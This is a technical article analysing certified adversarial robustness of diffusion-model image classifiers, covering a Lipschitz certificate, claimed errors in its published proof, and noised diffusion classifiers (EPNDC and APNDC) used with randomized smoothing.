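The diffusion loss, like the vote share in randomized smoothing, is an average over Gaussian noise, so its slope is also limited. Chen and colleagues use this limit to certify the plain diffusion classifier without a majority vote over noised copies.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be certifiable, explains that the rule for turning a Lipschitz constant into a radius applies to any classifier whose constant is known. Every trained network has a Lipschitz constant, but according to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), computing it exactly is NP-hard, and multiplying the bounds of successive layers can give an arbitrarily loose bound.

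According to the survey, a useful method needs a known constant and certificates large enough to matter. The diffusion classifier has a known constant without special architecture or training, but its certificates are very small.

### Moving the gradient off the network

Take one label and one noise level σ, and write z = x + σε for the noised image. The average squared error is

e(x) = ∫ N(z; x, σ²I) ‖h(z) − x‖² dz,

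where N(z; x, σ²I) is the density of the noise cloud around x. In this form the denoiser h depends only on z, the variable of integration. The image x appears in two other places, as the centre of the cloud and as the target from which the error is measured. Differentiating with respect to x therefore never involves the gradient of the network, which could be arbitrarily large.

Moving the centre of the cloud contributes the density's own gradient, which brings in a factor (z − x)/σ² = ε/σ. Moving the target contributes −2(h(z) − x). Together,

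∇e(x) = (1/σ) E_ε[ε ‖h(z) − x‖²] − 2 E_ε[h(z) − x].

The theorem assumes that all pixel values of the image and of the estimate lie between 0 and 1, which makes both terms averages of bounded quantities. A network's raw output can fall outside this range, but it can be clipped, which never increases the error because the true pixel values lie inside the range. Chen and colleagues also assume that h is differentiable. Clipping violates this assumption at the edges of the range, but the derivation doesn't need it.

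The cloud term's component in any fixed direction is the average of s‖h(z) − x‖²/σ, where s is the component of the noise in that direction. The squared error lies between 0 and D. The average of s times any function with values between 0 and 1 is at most 1/√(2π), the sharp constant from the analysis of smoothing, so the cloud term has norm at most D/(σ√(2π)). Each entry of h(z) − x lies between −1 and 1, so the target term has norm at most 2√D.

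The classifier divides the loss by D, which turns the squared error into a mean squared error per pixel value. Its slope is at most

1/(σ√(2π)) + 2/√D.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the two parts are 0.80 and 0.036. The cloud term dominates except at very heavy noise.

### The published theorem

Chen and colleagues reach a slightly different bound at each noise level, (√(2/π) + 2/√D)/σ_t. They average it over the T levels with the weights w_t, which limits the slope of each logit, and multiply by 1/(2√2) to pass from logits to probabilities. The result is their Theorem 3.1:

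|DC(x + δ)_y − DC(x)_y| ≤ L‖δ‖, with L = (1/(2√2)) (√(2/π) + 2/√D) (1/T) Σ_t w_t/σ_t.

DC(x)_y is the probability that the diffusion classifier gives to label y. The radius is (pA − pB)/(2L), or

R_DC = √2 T (pA − pB) / ((√(2/π) + 2/√D) Σ_t w_t/σ_t).

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Both require sampling, because each loss is an average over noise. Chen and colleagues suggest the empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error of a sample mean using the sample variance. The certificate then holds with high probability for an ideal classifier that averages over infinitely many noise draws. It covers only perturbed images whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1, because the squared error could otherwise exceed D.

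The formula closely resembles the constant bound for randomized smoothing, with an average of w_t/σ_t in place of 1/σ. Heavier noise again increases the radius and lowers accuracy, but Chen and colleagues point to two advantages of the diffusion classifier. Its network receives the image at many noise levels, including nearly clean ones, and the weights let the user choose how much each level counts.

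### Errors in the proof

The published proof contains three errors. Two affect the constants in opposite directions, and the third matters only at high noise.

In the proof, the target term is 2(h − x)/σ_t, but the derivation above gives −2(h − x). The sign doesn't affect the norm, but the factor 1/σ_t is an error. It seems to come from an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, which differentiates the error in the predicted noise. The target in that paper is the noise itself, (x_t − √α_t x)/σ_t, whose derivative has a factor of √α_t/σ_t. Converting the noise error to the error in the clean-image estimate removes the 1/σ_t. The extra factor makes the published bound too large when σ_t is below 1, which is harmless, and too small when σ_t is above 1.

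In the cloud term, Chen and colleagues take the constant √(2/π) from Salman and colleagues. It is twice the sharp value, but this error only makes the certificate smaller than it could be.

The error in the step from logits to probabilities is more serious, because it makes the certificate too large. When one logit changes, the probability p_y changes at rate p_y(1 − p_y) if the logit belongs to y, and at rate −p_y p_k if it belongs to another class k. The gradient of p_y in image space is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its rate. If every logit has slope at most G, the triangle inequality limits the size of this gradient to G times the sum of the absolute rates. That sum is 2p_y(1 − p_y), which never exceeds 1/2. Chen and colleagues instead use the square root of the sum of the squared rates, which never exceeds 1/(2√2), or about 0.354.

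A two-class example shows that the smaller constant is wrong. Let the logits be s and −s, where s is the position along a line, so both have slope 1 in absolute value. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), and its slope at s = 0 is 1/2.

The doubled constant makes the bound twice as large as it should be, while the softmax error makes it too small by a factor of √2. When the target term is negligible, the published constant is still √2 times larger than a correct proof requires. With D = 3,072 and the target term included, the comparison at noise level σ is between

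(0.399 + 0.036σ)/(2σ) from the corrected steps and 0.295/σ from the theorem.

The theorem's value is the larger one up to σ = 5.3.

A small refinement extends this range. The classifier compares labels, and the target x is the same for all of them, so x cancels when one label's gradient is subtracted from another's. The target term then reduces to −2E_ε[h_A − h_B], where h_A and h_B are the estimates under the two labels. Its norm is at most 2√D, compared with 4√D when the labels are treated separately. The gap between two logits therefore has a slope of at most √(2/π)/σ + 2/√D at each noise level. The slope of a probability is at most a quarter of this, because the gradient of p_y equals p_y Σ_k p_k(∇f_y − ∇f_k), where f_k is the logit of class k. With this argument, the published constant is large enough up to σ = 10.6.

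Higher noise levels don't necessarily invalidate the theorem, since only the weighted sum has to be large enough. The sum passes if

σ̄ = Σ_t w_t / Σ_t (w_t/σ_t)

is at most 10.6. This is a weighted harmonic mean of the noise levels, and the lowest levels pull it down strongly. For closely spaced levels from 0.002 to 80, the range that EDM uses, σ̄ is about 0.003 with the ELBO weights, 0.05 with EDM's training weights and 7.5 with uniform weights. (These values assume levels equally spaced in σ.) The formula for R_DC is therefore valid on CIFAR-10 in all three cases, although the published proof does not establish it. For larger images the target term is smaller and the limit is higher, at about 20 for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

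### Whether temperature matters

The factor 1/(DT) that multiplies the logits is the inverse of the softmax temperature. Chen and colleagues say that such a factor does not affect the certified radius, because it scales the Lipschitz constant and the gap between the outputs by the same proportion.

The remark is correct for logits but wrong for probabilities. If m is the gap between the top two logits and P is the fastest rate at which it can close, the radius is m/P, so any common factor cancels. In probability space, the radius is 2(pA − pB)/P, using the corrected slope of P/4. Doubling the logits doubles P, but pA − pB cannot grow in proportion because it never exceeds 1.

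The table gives the probability-space radius as a share of the logit-space radius.

| Gap m between the top two logits | Two classes | Ten classes, nine of them tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The share never exceeds 1, since pA − pB equals (pA + pB) tanh(m/2), which is at most m/2. Certifying the logits is therefore at least as good. With the published factor of 1/(2√2), the share for two classes would approach 1.41 at small gaps, and the certificate could extend past the point where the two logits meet.

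In their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe the classifier as having "O(1) Lipschitzness", meaning that its Lipschitz constant does not grow with the number of pixels. This is because the logits are divided by D. Without that division, the bound on the slope and the gap between the logits would both be D times larger, so a small constant is evidence of robustness only if it is small relative to the gap.

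### The radii obtained

The experiments certify the logits, so the error in the softmax step does not affect them. Chen and colleagues report these average radii:

| Weights in the diffusion loss | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.0002 |
| Uniform weights | 0.009 |
| Weights set to zero for noise levels up to 0.5 | 0.156 |

Changing one colour channel of one pixel by one brightness step is a perturbation of norm 1/255, or 0.0039. A radius of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of that, so it contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. A radius of 0.009 allows five of the 3,072 values to change by one step each. The much larger radius of 0.156 allows one value to change by 39 steps, or about half of the values to change by one step each.

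The paper's main text quotes only the largest of the three radii, 0.156, which is about 780 times the radius for the original weights. The other two appear in an appendix. The 0.156 radius is also for a different classifier, which ignores every noise level at which the image is still fairly clear. Chen and colleagues warn that this change makes certification easier but may reduce the true robustness, because the classifier then works from noisier images. They do not give the reweighted classifier's clean accuracy alongside its radius.

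They also set pA = 1 and pB = 0 in the formula for R_DC to get a ceiling of about 0.39. This number is less informative than it looks. Halving all the weights would double it to 0.78 without changing any prediction, because the ceiling holds the probability gap at 1. It also depends on which weights are chosen, yet the main text places it beside the result for the truncated weights and the appendix introduces it before any reweighting. The ceiling applies only to probabilities, so it does not limit radii computed from logits.

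Correcting the constants would improve the measured radii only slightly. In logit space the published bound is about 2.1 times too large when low noise levels dominate, so the average of 0.0002 might become 0.0004. The gain is smaller when high noise levels dominate. Even uniform weights on equally spaced levels from 0.5 to 80 give σ̄ = 15.7, below the limit of 24 for the logit-space bound. The three averages therefore remain valid lower bounds under these schedules.

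In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, the plain classifier still labelled 76.95% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacked with perturbations of norm up to 0.5. An attack may miss harmful perturbations, but the difference between 0.5 and 0.0002 is probably mainly due to the bound being loose.

### Why a worst-case slope gives so little

The corrected logit-space radius has a simple form. Let M be the difference in mean squared error between the runner-up label and the top label, averaged over noise levels with the weights w_t. Then

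R = σ̄M / (√(2/π) + 2σ̄/√D).

When σ̄ is small, this is about 1.25σ̄M. A large radius therefore requires both a high effective noise level and a large difference between the labels' errors, and the original classifier has neither.

The effective noise level is low because each level contributes w_t/σ_t to the slope but only w_t to the gap. With the ELBO weights and a lowest level of 0.002, 87.5% of the slope comes from levels between 0.002 and 0.004, where the label hardly affects the estimate. M cannot exceed 1, so with these weights no image could have a certified radius above 0.004, even if the denoiser recovered the image exactly under the right label and inverted every black and white pixel under the wrong one.

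This also explains why dropping the low noise levels has such a large effect. With uniform weights on levels equally spaced in σ, the levels up to 0.5 make up less than 1% of the total but contribute 52% of the slope. They contribute 99% under EDM's sampling schedule, which places more of its levels at low noise. Removing these levels reduces the gap between labels somewhat but removes most of the slope.

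The difference M is small because denoisers remove noise accurately under any label. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so guessing the average picture gives a mean squared error of about 0.06. If the estimate under the runner-up label is no worse than this guess, M is at most 0.06. With EDM's training weights and σ̄ = 0.05, the radius is then at most 0.004, about one brightness step. The bound on the slope, by contrast, allows for errors that vary over the full range from 0 to 1.

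Like the constant bound for smoothing, the certificate assumes that the gap closes at the maximum rate all the way from x to x + δ. The gap would close that fast only if the two labels' errors jumped between their extremes in opposite directions, at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at every noise level. A network trained to remove noise from photographs is very unlikely to behave this way, but the only fact about the network that the theorem uses is the range of its output.

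### Measured gradients

Chen and colleagues also directly measured the norm of the classifier's gradient on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, and used an optimisation algorithm to search for its largest value. Every gradient norm was below 0.02, so they suggest that the Lipschitz constant on this dataset is smaller than 0.02.

This measurement cannot replace the theorem, because a certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. That constant is the largest slope anywhere in the region, so the slopes found at particular points give only a lower bound. A search may miss a small area where the output changes quickly. Certifying one image would require a proven limit on the slope at every point of the ball around it.

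The value of 0.02 is also hard to interpret without the corresponding gap between class probabilities. If it were a proven bound on the slope of the probabilities, a gap of 1 would give a radius of 25, but a gap of 0.016, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.508 and 0.492, would give a radius of only 0.4. Dividing by D shrinks the gap because it flattens the probabilities.

### Tighter bounds

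Chen and colleagues believe the plain diffusion classifier is more robust than its certificate indicates, and leave a better bound to future work. They suggest imitating the stronger smoothness result for randomized smoothing, where the permitted slope depends on the output. No tighter certificate for the plain classifier seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The suggestion can be worked out for one noise level. Let a be the mean squared error at x under some label, and let r be the size of the perturbation. While the target stays fixed, the error is the Gaussian average of a function between 0 and 1, so moving the cloud changes Φ⁻¹(a) by at most r/σ. Moving the target then changes the root mean squared error by at most r/√D, by the triangle inequality. After the perturbation the error is therefore at most

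(√Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/σ) + r/√D)²,

and a matching lower bound has minus signs in place of the plus signs. The prediction is safe as long as the upper bound for the top label stays below the lower bound for every other label. With several noise levels, the same test applies to the weighted sums.

The improvement comes from the small size of a. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the errors under the top two labels are 0.010 and 0.012. The constant bound certifies a radius of 0.0012. The bound that depends on the output certifies about 0.016, or 13 times as much, because a Gaussian average close to 0 can rise only slowly. This is still far below 0.5, because the two errors are so close that a slow rise in one and a slow fall in the other soon reverse their order.

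A Lipschitz base classifier can also be combined with randomized smoothing. Chen and colleagues show that a base function with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L gives a smoother average than an arbitrary function does. With smoothing noise of σ = 1, the worst case is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope L. They conclude that the resulting constant has no analytical solution and recommend numerical methods.

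Integration by parts does give a closed form, however. The average of s f(s) over standard normal s equals the average of f′(s), which for the ramp is L times the probability that s falls in the rising part. The probability is largest when that part is centred on zero, so the smoothed function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L(2Φ(1/(2L)) − 1).

This is 0.383 for L = 1 and 0.341 for L = 0.5, compared with 0.399 for an arbitrary f. The gain is modest unless the base function is very smooth. It also requires averaging the base classifier's scores rather than its votes, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* studies the same combination for classifiers in general, but not for diffusion classifiers.

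*Position* (2025), a paper on the practical limits of certified robustness, notes that global Lipschitz methods often certify smaller radii than randomized smoothing but can be ten times faster. Ordinary networks are fast to certify this way because they need only one forward pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* points out. The diffusion classifier doesn't have this speed advantage, since it must estimate an average error for every class at many noise levels before it can certify anything.

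## Classifying noised images so that smoothing applies

Randomized smoothing avoids the main weakness of the Lipschitz certificate because its bound on the slope shrinks as the vote over noised copies of the image becomes more one-sided. To use it, Chen and colleagues turn the diffusion classifier into a base classifier that votes on the noised copies x_τ = x_0 + σ_τ ε, where τ is the diffusion step at which the noise level equals the smoothing noise. As *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) points out, the method essentially needs a base classifier that is accurate on images with Gaussian noise, and the plain diffusion classifier is not.

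### The wrong likelihood for a noised image

The plain classifier estimates log p(x_0|y), which measures how probable its input is as a clean picture of class y. A noised copy is extremely improbable as a clean picture of any class, and the label that gives it the highest probability may have little to do with the object in the picture.

A simple case shows how badly this can go. Suppose pictures have 3,072 independent Gaussian pixel values, measured from mid-grey. Low-contrast pictures have a standard deviation of 0.2 and high-contrast pictures 0.3. For clean pictures the best rule compares the mean squared pixel value with

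ln(0.09/0.04) / (1/0.04 − 1/0.09) = 0.058.

Smoothing noise with σ_τ = 0.25 adds 0.0625 to a picture's mean square, bringing it to about 0.1025 for a low-contrast picture and 0.1525 for a high-contrast one. Both are far above the plain classifier's threshold, so it labels every noised copy "high contrast", even with a perfect denoiser. The correct threshold for noised pictures is 0.124. A classifier that used it would almost never make a mistake, because the mean square varies by only about 0.003 or 0.004 among pictures of the same kind.

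A further problem for a trained network is that it receives the wrong noise level. The plain classifier adds noise of level σ_t to an input that already contains smoothing noise of level σ_τ, so the total noise level is √(σ_τ² + σ_t²), but the classifier passes only σ_t to the network. At σ_t = 0.01, the image contains 25 times as much noise as σ_t indicates, so the network treats most of the smoothing noise as part of the picture.

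Classifying x_τ requires p(x_τ|y), the probability of x_τ among noised pictures of class y. A diffusion model already defines this probability, because it passes through every noise level as it turns pure noise into a picture. Estimating p(x_τ|y) therefore requires no retraining. Chen and colleagues call a classifier built this way a noised diffusion classifier and propose two versions.

### A lower bound on log p(x_τ|y)

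The derivation follows the one for clean images, but the chain of noise levels ends at τ and not at zero. Starting from pure noise, the model can reach x_τ along many paths x_T, x_{T−1}, …, x_{τ+1}, and p(x_τ|y) adds up all of them. The bound considers only paths that the forward process would produce by adding more noise to x_τ:

x_t = x_τ + √(σ_t² − σ_τ²) ε.

Let q denote the forward process and p the model. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

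log p(x_τ|y) ≥ −Σ_{t=τ+1}^{T−1} E[KL(q(x_t|x_{t+1}, x_τ) ‖ p(x_t|x_{t+1}, y))] + E[log p(x_τ|x_{τ+1}, y)] − KL(q(x_T|x_τ) ‖ p(x_T)).

Each KL term compares a posterior with the model's prediction under label y, as in the bound for clean images, but here the posterior is conditioned on x_τ instead of x_0.

The last term does not depend on the label. Chen and colleagues treat the middle term as a constant, although it does depend on the label. The label's effect on the middle term shrinks in proportion to the spacing between noise levels, so leaving the term out does little harm when the levels are close together.

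Both distributions are Gaussian. Given x_τ and x_{t+1}, the posterior mean lies on the straight line between them:

m_q = ((σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) x_τ + (σ_t² − σ_τ²) x_{t+1}) / (σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²).

The model's mean is the same weighted average as in image generation, now with a label:

m_p = ((σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) + σ_t² x_{t+1}) / σ_{t+1}².

Chen and colleagues weight the squared distance between these means by

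w_t^(τ) = (σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²) / (2(σ_t² − σ_τ²)(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²)),

which gives their Theorem 3.2:

log p(x_τ|y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t^(τ) E‖m_q − m_p‖².

The theorem as printed starts the sum at t = τ, where the weight divides by zero. The appendix correctly starts it at t = τ + 1.

The weight itself contains a second slip. It is one over twice the variance of the posterior, whereas the KL divergence in the bound calls for the variance of the model's step. The two variances are equal for clean images but differ when τ is above zero. With the model as Chen and colleagues define it, the correct weight is

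σ_{t+1}² / (2σ_t²(σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²)).

For small, equal steps, the printed weight is about twice the correct weight at the first level above σ_τ, 1.5 times at the second and 1.33 times at the third. The discrepancy disappears as the spacing shrinks.

### EPNDC

The Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) uses this bound as its score. For one noised copy x_τ it works as follows:

1. For each chosen noise level σ_{t+1} above σ_τ, add noise to x_τ to form x_{t+1}.
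2. Run the denoiser on x_{t+1} under every label.
3. Compute m_q, which is the same for all labels, and m_p for each label.
4. Multiply the squared distance between them by the weight, and add up the results over the noise levels.
5. Put a minus sign in front of each label's total to obtain its logit. The vote goes to the label with the smallest total.

The printed pseudocode for both noised classifiers omits the minus sign in the last step. It exponentiates the positive sum and picks the largest value, so a literal implementation would vote for the label with the worst fit. The theorem and a summary table in the appendix have the correct sign.

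The formula looks quite different from the diffusion loss for clean images, but some algebra brings it back to the same form. The difference between the means is

m_q − m_p = ((σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²)/σ_{t+1}²) (x̃ − h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y)),

where

x̃ = (σ_{t+1}² x_τ − σ_τ² x_{t+1}) / (σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²).

With the corrected weight, each term of the loss becomes

½ (1/σ_t² − 1/σ_{t+1}²) ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − x̃‖².

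This is the ELBO term for a clean image, with x̃ in place of x_0. So EPNDC also uses the denoiser to predict a clean image under each label, but it measures the error against x̃, a substitute for the original image that it can compute from x_τ and x_{t+1}.

The substitute x̃ is the clean image plus Gaussian noise. Substituting x_τ = x_0 + n_1 and x_{t+1} = x_τ + n_2 gives

x̃ = x_0 + n_1 − (σ_τ²/(σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²)) n_2.

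This noise is independent of n_1 + n_2, the noise in the denoiser's input, so the denoiser cannot predict it. Averaged over all the noise, the error against x̃ therefore equals the error against the true image plus a constant that is the same for every label. This lets EPNDC compare labels without access to the clean image.

But the target for any single copy is very noisy. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise per pixel value for σ_τ = 0.25. The last column gives the part that comes from n_2, which changes with each new draw.

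| Noise level σ_{t+1} | Noise in the target x̃ | Part from the fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Pixel values in CIFAR-10 also have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the target always contains at least as much noise as image signal. It is noisiest just above σ_τ, where the ELBO weight is largest.

### The weights that work

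The derived weights again perform poorly in practice. Chen and colleagues measured EPNDC's accuracy on the same 512 CIFAR-10 test images as in their other experiments, using the EDM network and smoothing noise σ_τ = 0.25.

| Weight | Accuracy on noised images |
|---|---|
| Derived weight, set to zero for noise levels up to 1 | 82.8% |
| Normalized weight | 81.6% |
| "Linear" weight, set to zero for noise levels up to 0.5 | 77.0% |
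| Derived weight | 67.5% |
| "Linear" weight | 43.8% |

The two best results differ by about six images, which is too few to rank them. Truncating the derived weight improves the result by 15 points, far more than the sampling error.

Truncation discards most of the ELBO's weight, since with weights proportional to 1/σ³, the levels above 1 make up only 6% of the total weight above 0.25. The truncated sum is still a lower bound, but on the expected log-likelihood after adding more noise to x_τ, up to level 1. With an ideal denoiser, truncation could not improve accuracy, because the full sum would give the exact log-likelihood ratio between labels, and for equally common classes no rule that uses only x_τ can be more accurate than picking the most likely label.

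The improvement must therefore come from errors that the theory leaves out, either in the network or in the estimation of the loss. The experiments with clean images suggest that a trained network has accidental differences between labels at low noise. The noisy target adds random error at the same levels. The cubic weight magnifies both, and the table does not separate their effects.

Chen and colleagues give the normalized weight as 1/‖m_q − m_p‖². If they computed it separately for each label, every weighted error would equal 1 and the classifier could not tell the labels apart. Since the classifier reached 81.6%, the divisor must be shared between labels, for instance as an average over them. Such a weight makes all noise levels contribute about equally to the total, which is very different from the ELBO's weighting.

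The accompanying text contradicts the table. One appendix states that the alternative weights were less effective than the derived weight, although three of the four did better. Another calls the derived weight the worst of all, although the untruncated linear weight scored almost 24 points lower. The results support only the narrower conclusion that the derived weight is a poor choice and that dropping the lowest noise levels helps both weights on which Chen and colleagues tried it.

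For EPNDC, they propose multiplying the derived weight by the ratio of EDM's training weight to the ELBO weight for clean images. They argue that the training weight cannot simply replace the derived one, because the familiar factor (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³ does not appear in the formula for noised images. The factor does appear once the loss is written in terms of x̃, so for closely spaced noise levels their proposal amounts to giving the squared error ‖h − x̃‖² EDM's training weight. The resulting score is no longer the ELBO of log p(x_τ|y).

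They also tried to learn the weights from data, but the squared distance between the means varied too much for this to work well. Learning still took too long when they used spline interpolation to reduce the number of parameters. They leave the best weighting an open question. Future weightings should be chosen on separate images, because choosing the best one from this table would tune the classifier on its own test set.

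### APNDC

The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) replaces the noisy target with a denoised one. It first runs the denoiser on x_τ without a label, which gives h(x_τ, σ_τ), an estimate of the clean image. It then approximates the posterior as if this estimate were the true clean image:

q(x_t|x_{t+1}, x_τ) ≈ q(x_t|x_{t+1}, x_0 = h(x_τ, σ_τ)).

On the left, the posterior depends on the noised copy that the classifier actually received. On the right, the copy matters only through its denoised version. The new posterior has the same variance as the model's step, so the KL divergence takes the same simple form as for clean images. The loss for label y is

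Σ_{t>τ} ((σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³) ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − h(x_τ, σ_τ)‖².

The vote goes to the label whose estimates at higher noise levels best match the estimate made at level σ_τ without a label. If x_τ shows a dog under light noise, the unlabelled estimate will look like that dog. The denoiser will usually come closer to that estimate from a much noisier version when given the label "dog" than when given "cat".

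All three diffusion classifiers therefore compute a weighted sum of squared errors, and differ mainly in the target and the range of noise levels.

| Classifier | Input | Target for the labelled estimates | Noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | x_0 | x_0 | All |
| EPNDC | x_τ | x̃, the clean image plus noise | Above σ_τ |
| APNDC | x_τ | h(x_τ, σ_τ), the denoised image | Above σ_τ |

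The denoised target is blurred, but much closer to the original than x̃ is. At σ_τ = 0.25, even a denoiser that processed each pixel value separately could halve the squared error in x_τ, and a diffusion network also uses the surrounding picture. Denoising takes one extra network pass per noised copy, so with ten classes and 100 noise levels, each copy needs 1,001 passes instead of 1,000.

The target has to be the same for every label. If it depended on the label, a wrong label could shift the target and the estimates in the same direction, which would hide the error. APNDC therefore needs either a network that also works without a label or a second network trained without labels.

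### The ensemble interpretation

Chen and colleagues describe APNDC as an ensemble of EPNDCs that needs almost no extra computation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), they write that APNDC's bound averages EPNDC's "over all noisy samples derived from a single image". That image is the denoised one, and each sample is made by adding fresh noise of level σ_τ to it. They show that APNDC's loss gives a lower bound on the expected log-likelihood of these samples.

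The formula for x̃ shows why this average needs no extra sampling. Each re-noised copy has its own target x̃, which equals the denoised image plus noise that is independent of the network's input x_{t+1}. Averaging over the copies that could have led to the same x_{t+1} removes this noise from the target, leaving the denoised image. The average EPNDC error is then

‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − h(x_τ, σ_τ)‖² + Dσ_τ²σ_{t+1}²/(σ_{t+1}² − σ_τ²).

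The second term is the same for all labels, so APNDC obtains the result of infinitely many comparisons from one.

APNDC's ensemble is a single network applied to variations on one denoised image, whereas an ordinary ensemble combines different models, which may correct each other's mistakes. The variations contain no information about the object beyond what is in x_τ, so if the likelihoods were exact, EPNDC would be at least as accurate as APNDC. APNDC's better results must therefore come from less random error, more suitable weights or both. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute EPNDC's lower accuracy to its weights and to the lack of an ensemble.

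### Two descriptions of the noisy samples

The paper describes the noisy images x_t in two incompatible ways. APNDC adds noise of level σ_t to the denoised image in the bound behind the ensemble interpretation, but in a later remark it adds noise to x_τ, which requires a standard deviation of √(σ_t² − σ_τ²) to reach the same level. The conference version keeps both descriptions, and the pseudocode does not specify how to draw x_t.

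Each description follows from a different part of the derivation. Replacing the posterior inside EPNDC's bound leaves the samples centred on x_τ, while the bound on the re-noised copies centres them on the denoised image. The ensemble argument applies only to the second version, because in the first the noise in x_τ remains in every x_t.

The version centred on x_τ has a separate justification. Once x_τ is known, further noise has no connection with the clean image behind it. An ideal unlabelled denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_τ. It follows that, for a given x_{t+1},

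E[‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − x_0‖² | x_τ] = ‖h(x_{t+1}, σ_{t+1}, y) − h(x_τ, σ_τ)‖² + a term without y.

The left side averages the error over every clean image that could have produced x_τ, weighting each image by its probability. This version therefore scores a label by its expected error on the unknown clean image.

Whether APNDC adds noise to x_τ or to the denoised image also affects how it differs from a simpler method, which denoises x_τ and gives the result to the plain diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues say that APNDC differs by using only noise levels above σ_τ and by adding noise to x_τ. If it adds noise to the denoised image, only the first difference remains. Leaving out the lower levels makes sense because they test fine detail, which the denoiser has already blurred or invented. APNDC had higher certified accuracy than the simpler method in their experiments, but this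 comparison does not show which way of adding noise was used or how much it matters.

### Why the certificate does not depend on the likelihood estimate

The approximations above affect the base classifier's accuracy but not the validity of the certificate. The smoothing theorem covers the worst case among all functions with the observed vote share, including any noised diffusion classifier. Its radius therefore remains a correct lower bound even if the network is badly trained, the weights are wrong or the ELBO is far below the likelihood.

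Smoothing only requires the denoiser to produce an output that leads to a vote. This is a weaker requirement than that of the Lipschitz certificate, which needed estimates between 0 and 1 and a correct constant for the slope of the loss.

The noised classifiers are also random, because they draw new noise to form each x_{t+1}. Two votes on the same x_τ may differ. To see why this is allowed, let F(x_τ) be the probability, over the internal noise, that the classifier votes for class A. F is an ordinary function with values between 0 and 1, and the class's overall vote share is

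pA = E_ε[F(x_0 + σ_τ ε)].

The worst-case argument applies to any such function. If every vote uses fresh internal noise, the votes are independent trials with success probability pA, as the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. The votes remain independent even when all labels within one vote share the same noisy x_{t+1}.

Reusing one fixed set of internal noise for all votes is also valid, but the certificate then covers only the classifier that uses that noise. It would not apply if a user later drew different noise.

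The proof requires that the smoothing noise be Gaussian with the stated σ_τ and that the base classifier use the image only through x_τ. Any later processing, such as clipping pixel values or ruling out unlikely classes early, counts as part of the base classifier. Using the clean image x_0 as the target would break the proof, since an attacker who changes the image would also change the base classifier. EPNDC and APNDC avoid this by constructing their targets from x_τ.

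A certificate can be valid even when the predicted label is wrong. In the contrast example, the plain classifier labels almost every noised copy "high contrast". With 10,000 unanimous votes and σ_τ = 0.25, it gets a certified radius of 0.80 on every picture, including the low-contrast half that it labels incorrectly. Its certified accuracy at that radius is therefore only 50%.

Better likelihood estimates help by raising the share of correct votes. At σ_τ = 0.25, an image with 67.5% of its votes for the right class has a radius of about 0.11, ignoring sampling error. With 82.8% of the votes the radius is 0.24. (These shares match two average accuracies from the weight experiment, but the share for an individual image can be much higher or lower.)

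The method reduces accuracy because the noised classifiers never receive an image with less noise than σ_τ. Chen and colleagues warn that even slight noise can make low-resolution images unrecognisable when there are many classes. They recommend the plain classifier for practical use, based on intuition and on tests under attack, although the noised classifiers have larger proven radii.

### The Gaussian example with votes

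In the one-dimensional example, with two Gaussian classes centred on +1 and −1 and an input of 0.4, the certificate can be worked out exactly. Smoothing noise widens both classes equally, from a variance of s² = 0.25 to s² + σ_τ². The log-likelihood ratio for a noised copy is

log p(x_τ|+1) − log p(x_τ|−1) = 2x_τ/(s² + σ_τ²).

EPNDC's loss reproduces this ratio. With ideal denoisers, the expected difference between the two labels' errors at noise level σ is 4σ⁴x_τ/(s² + σ²)². Weighting it by 1/σ³ and integrating from σ_τ to infinity gives 2x_τ/(s² + σ_τ²).

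APNDC gives a different number because it uses the denoised value g = h(x_τ, σ_τ). If it adds noise to g, the difference in loss is 2g/(s² + σ_τ²). For σ_τ = 0.5 and a copy equal to 0.4, the results are as follows.

| Classifier | Difference in loss | Probability of the class at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| EPNDC (exact) | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| APNDC, noise added to the denoised value | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| APNDC, noise added to x_τ | 2.33 | 0.91 |

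APNDC is overconfident here because the denoiser already favours the more likely class, moving the value from 0.4 to 0.53, towards +1, and APNDC then treats 0.53 as the evidence. The vote does not change, because g always has the same sign as x_τ. Smoothing counts only votes, so all three methods produce the same certificate in this example.

Each votes for +1 exactly when x_τ is positive. The vote share is therefore pA = Φ(0.4/σ_τ), and the radius is

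R = σ_τ Φ⁻¹(Φ(0.4/σ_τ)) = 0.4.

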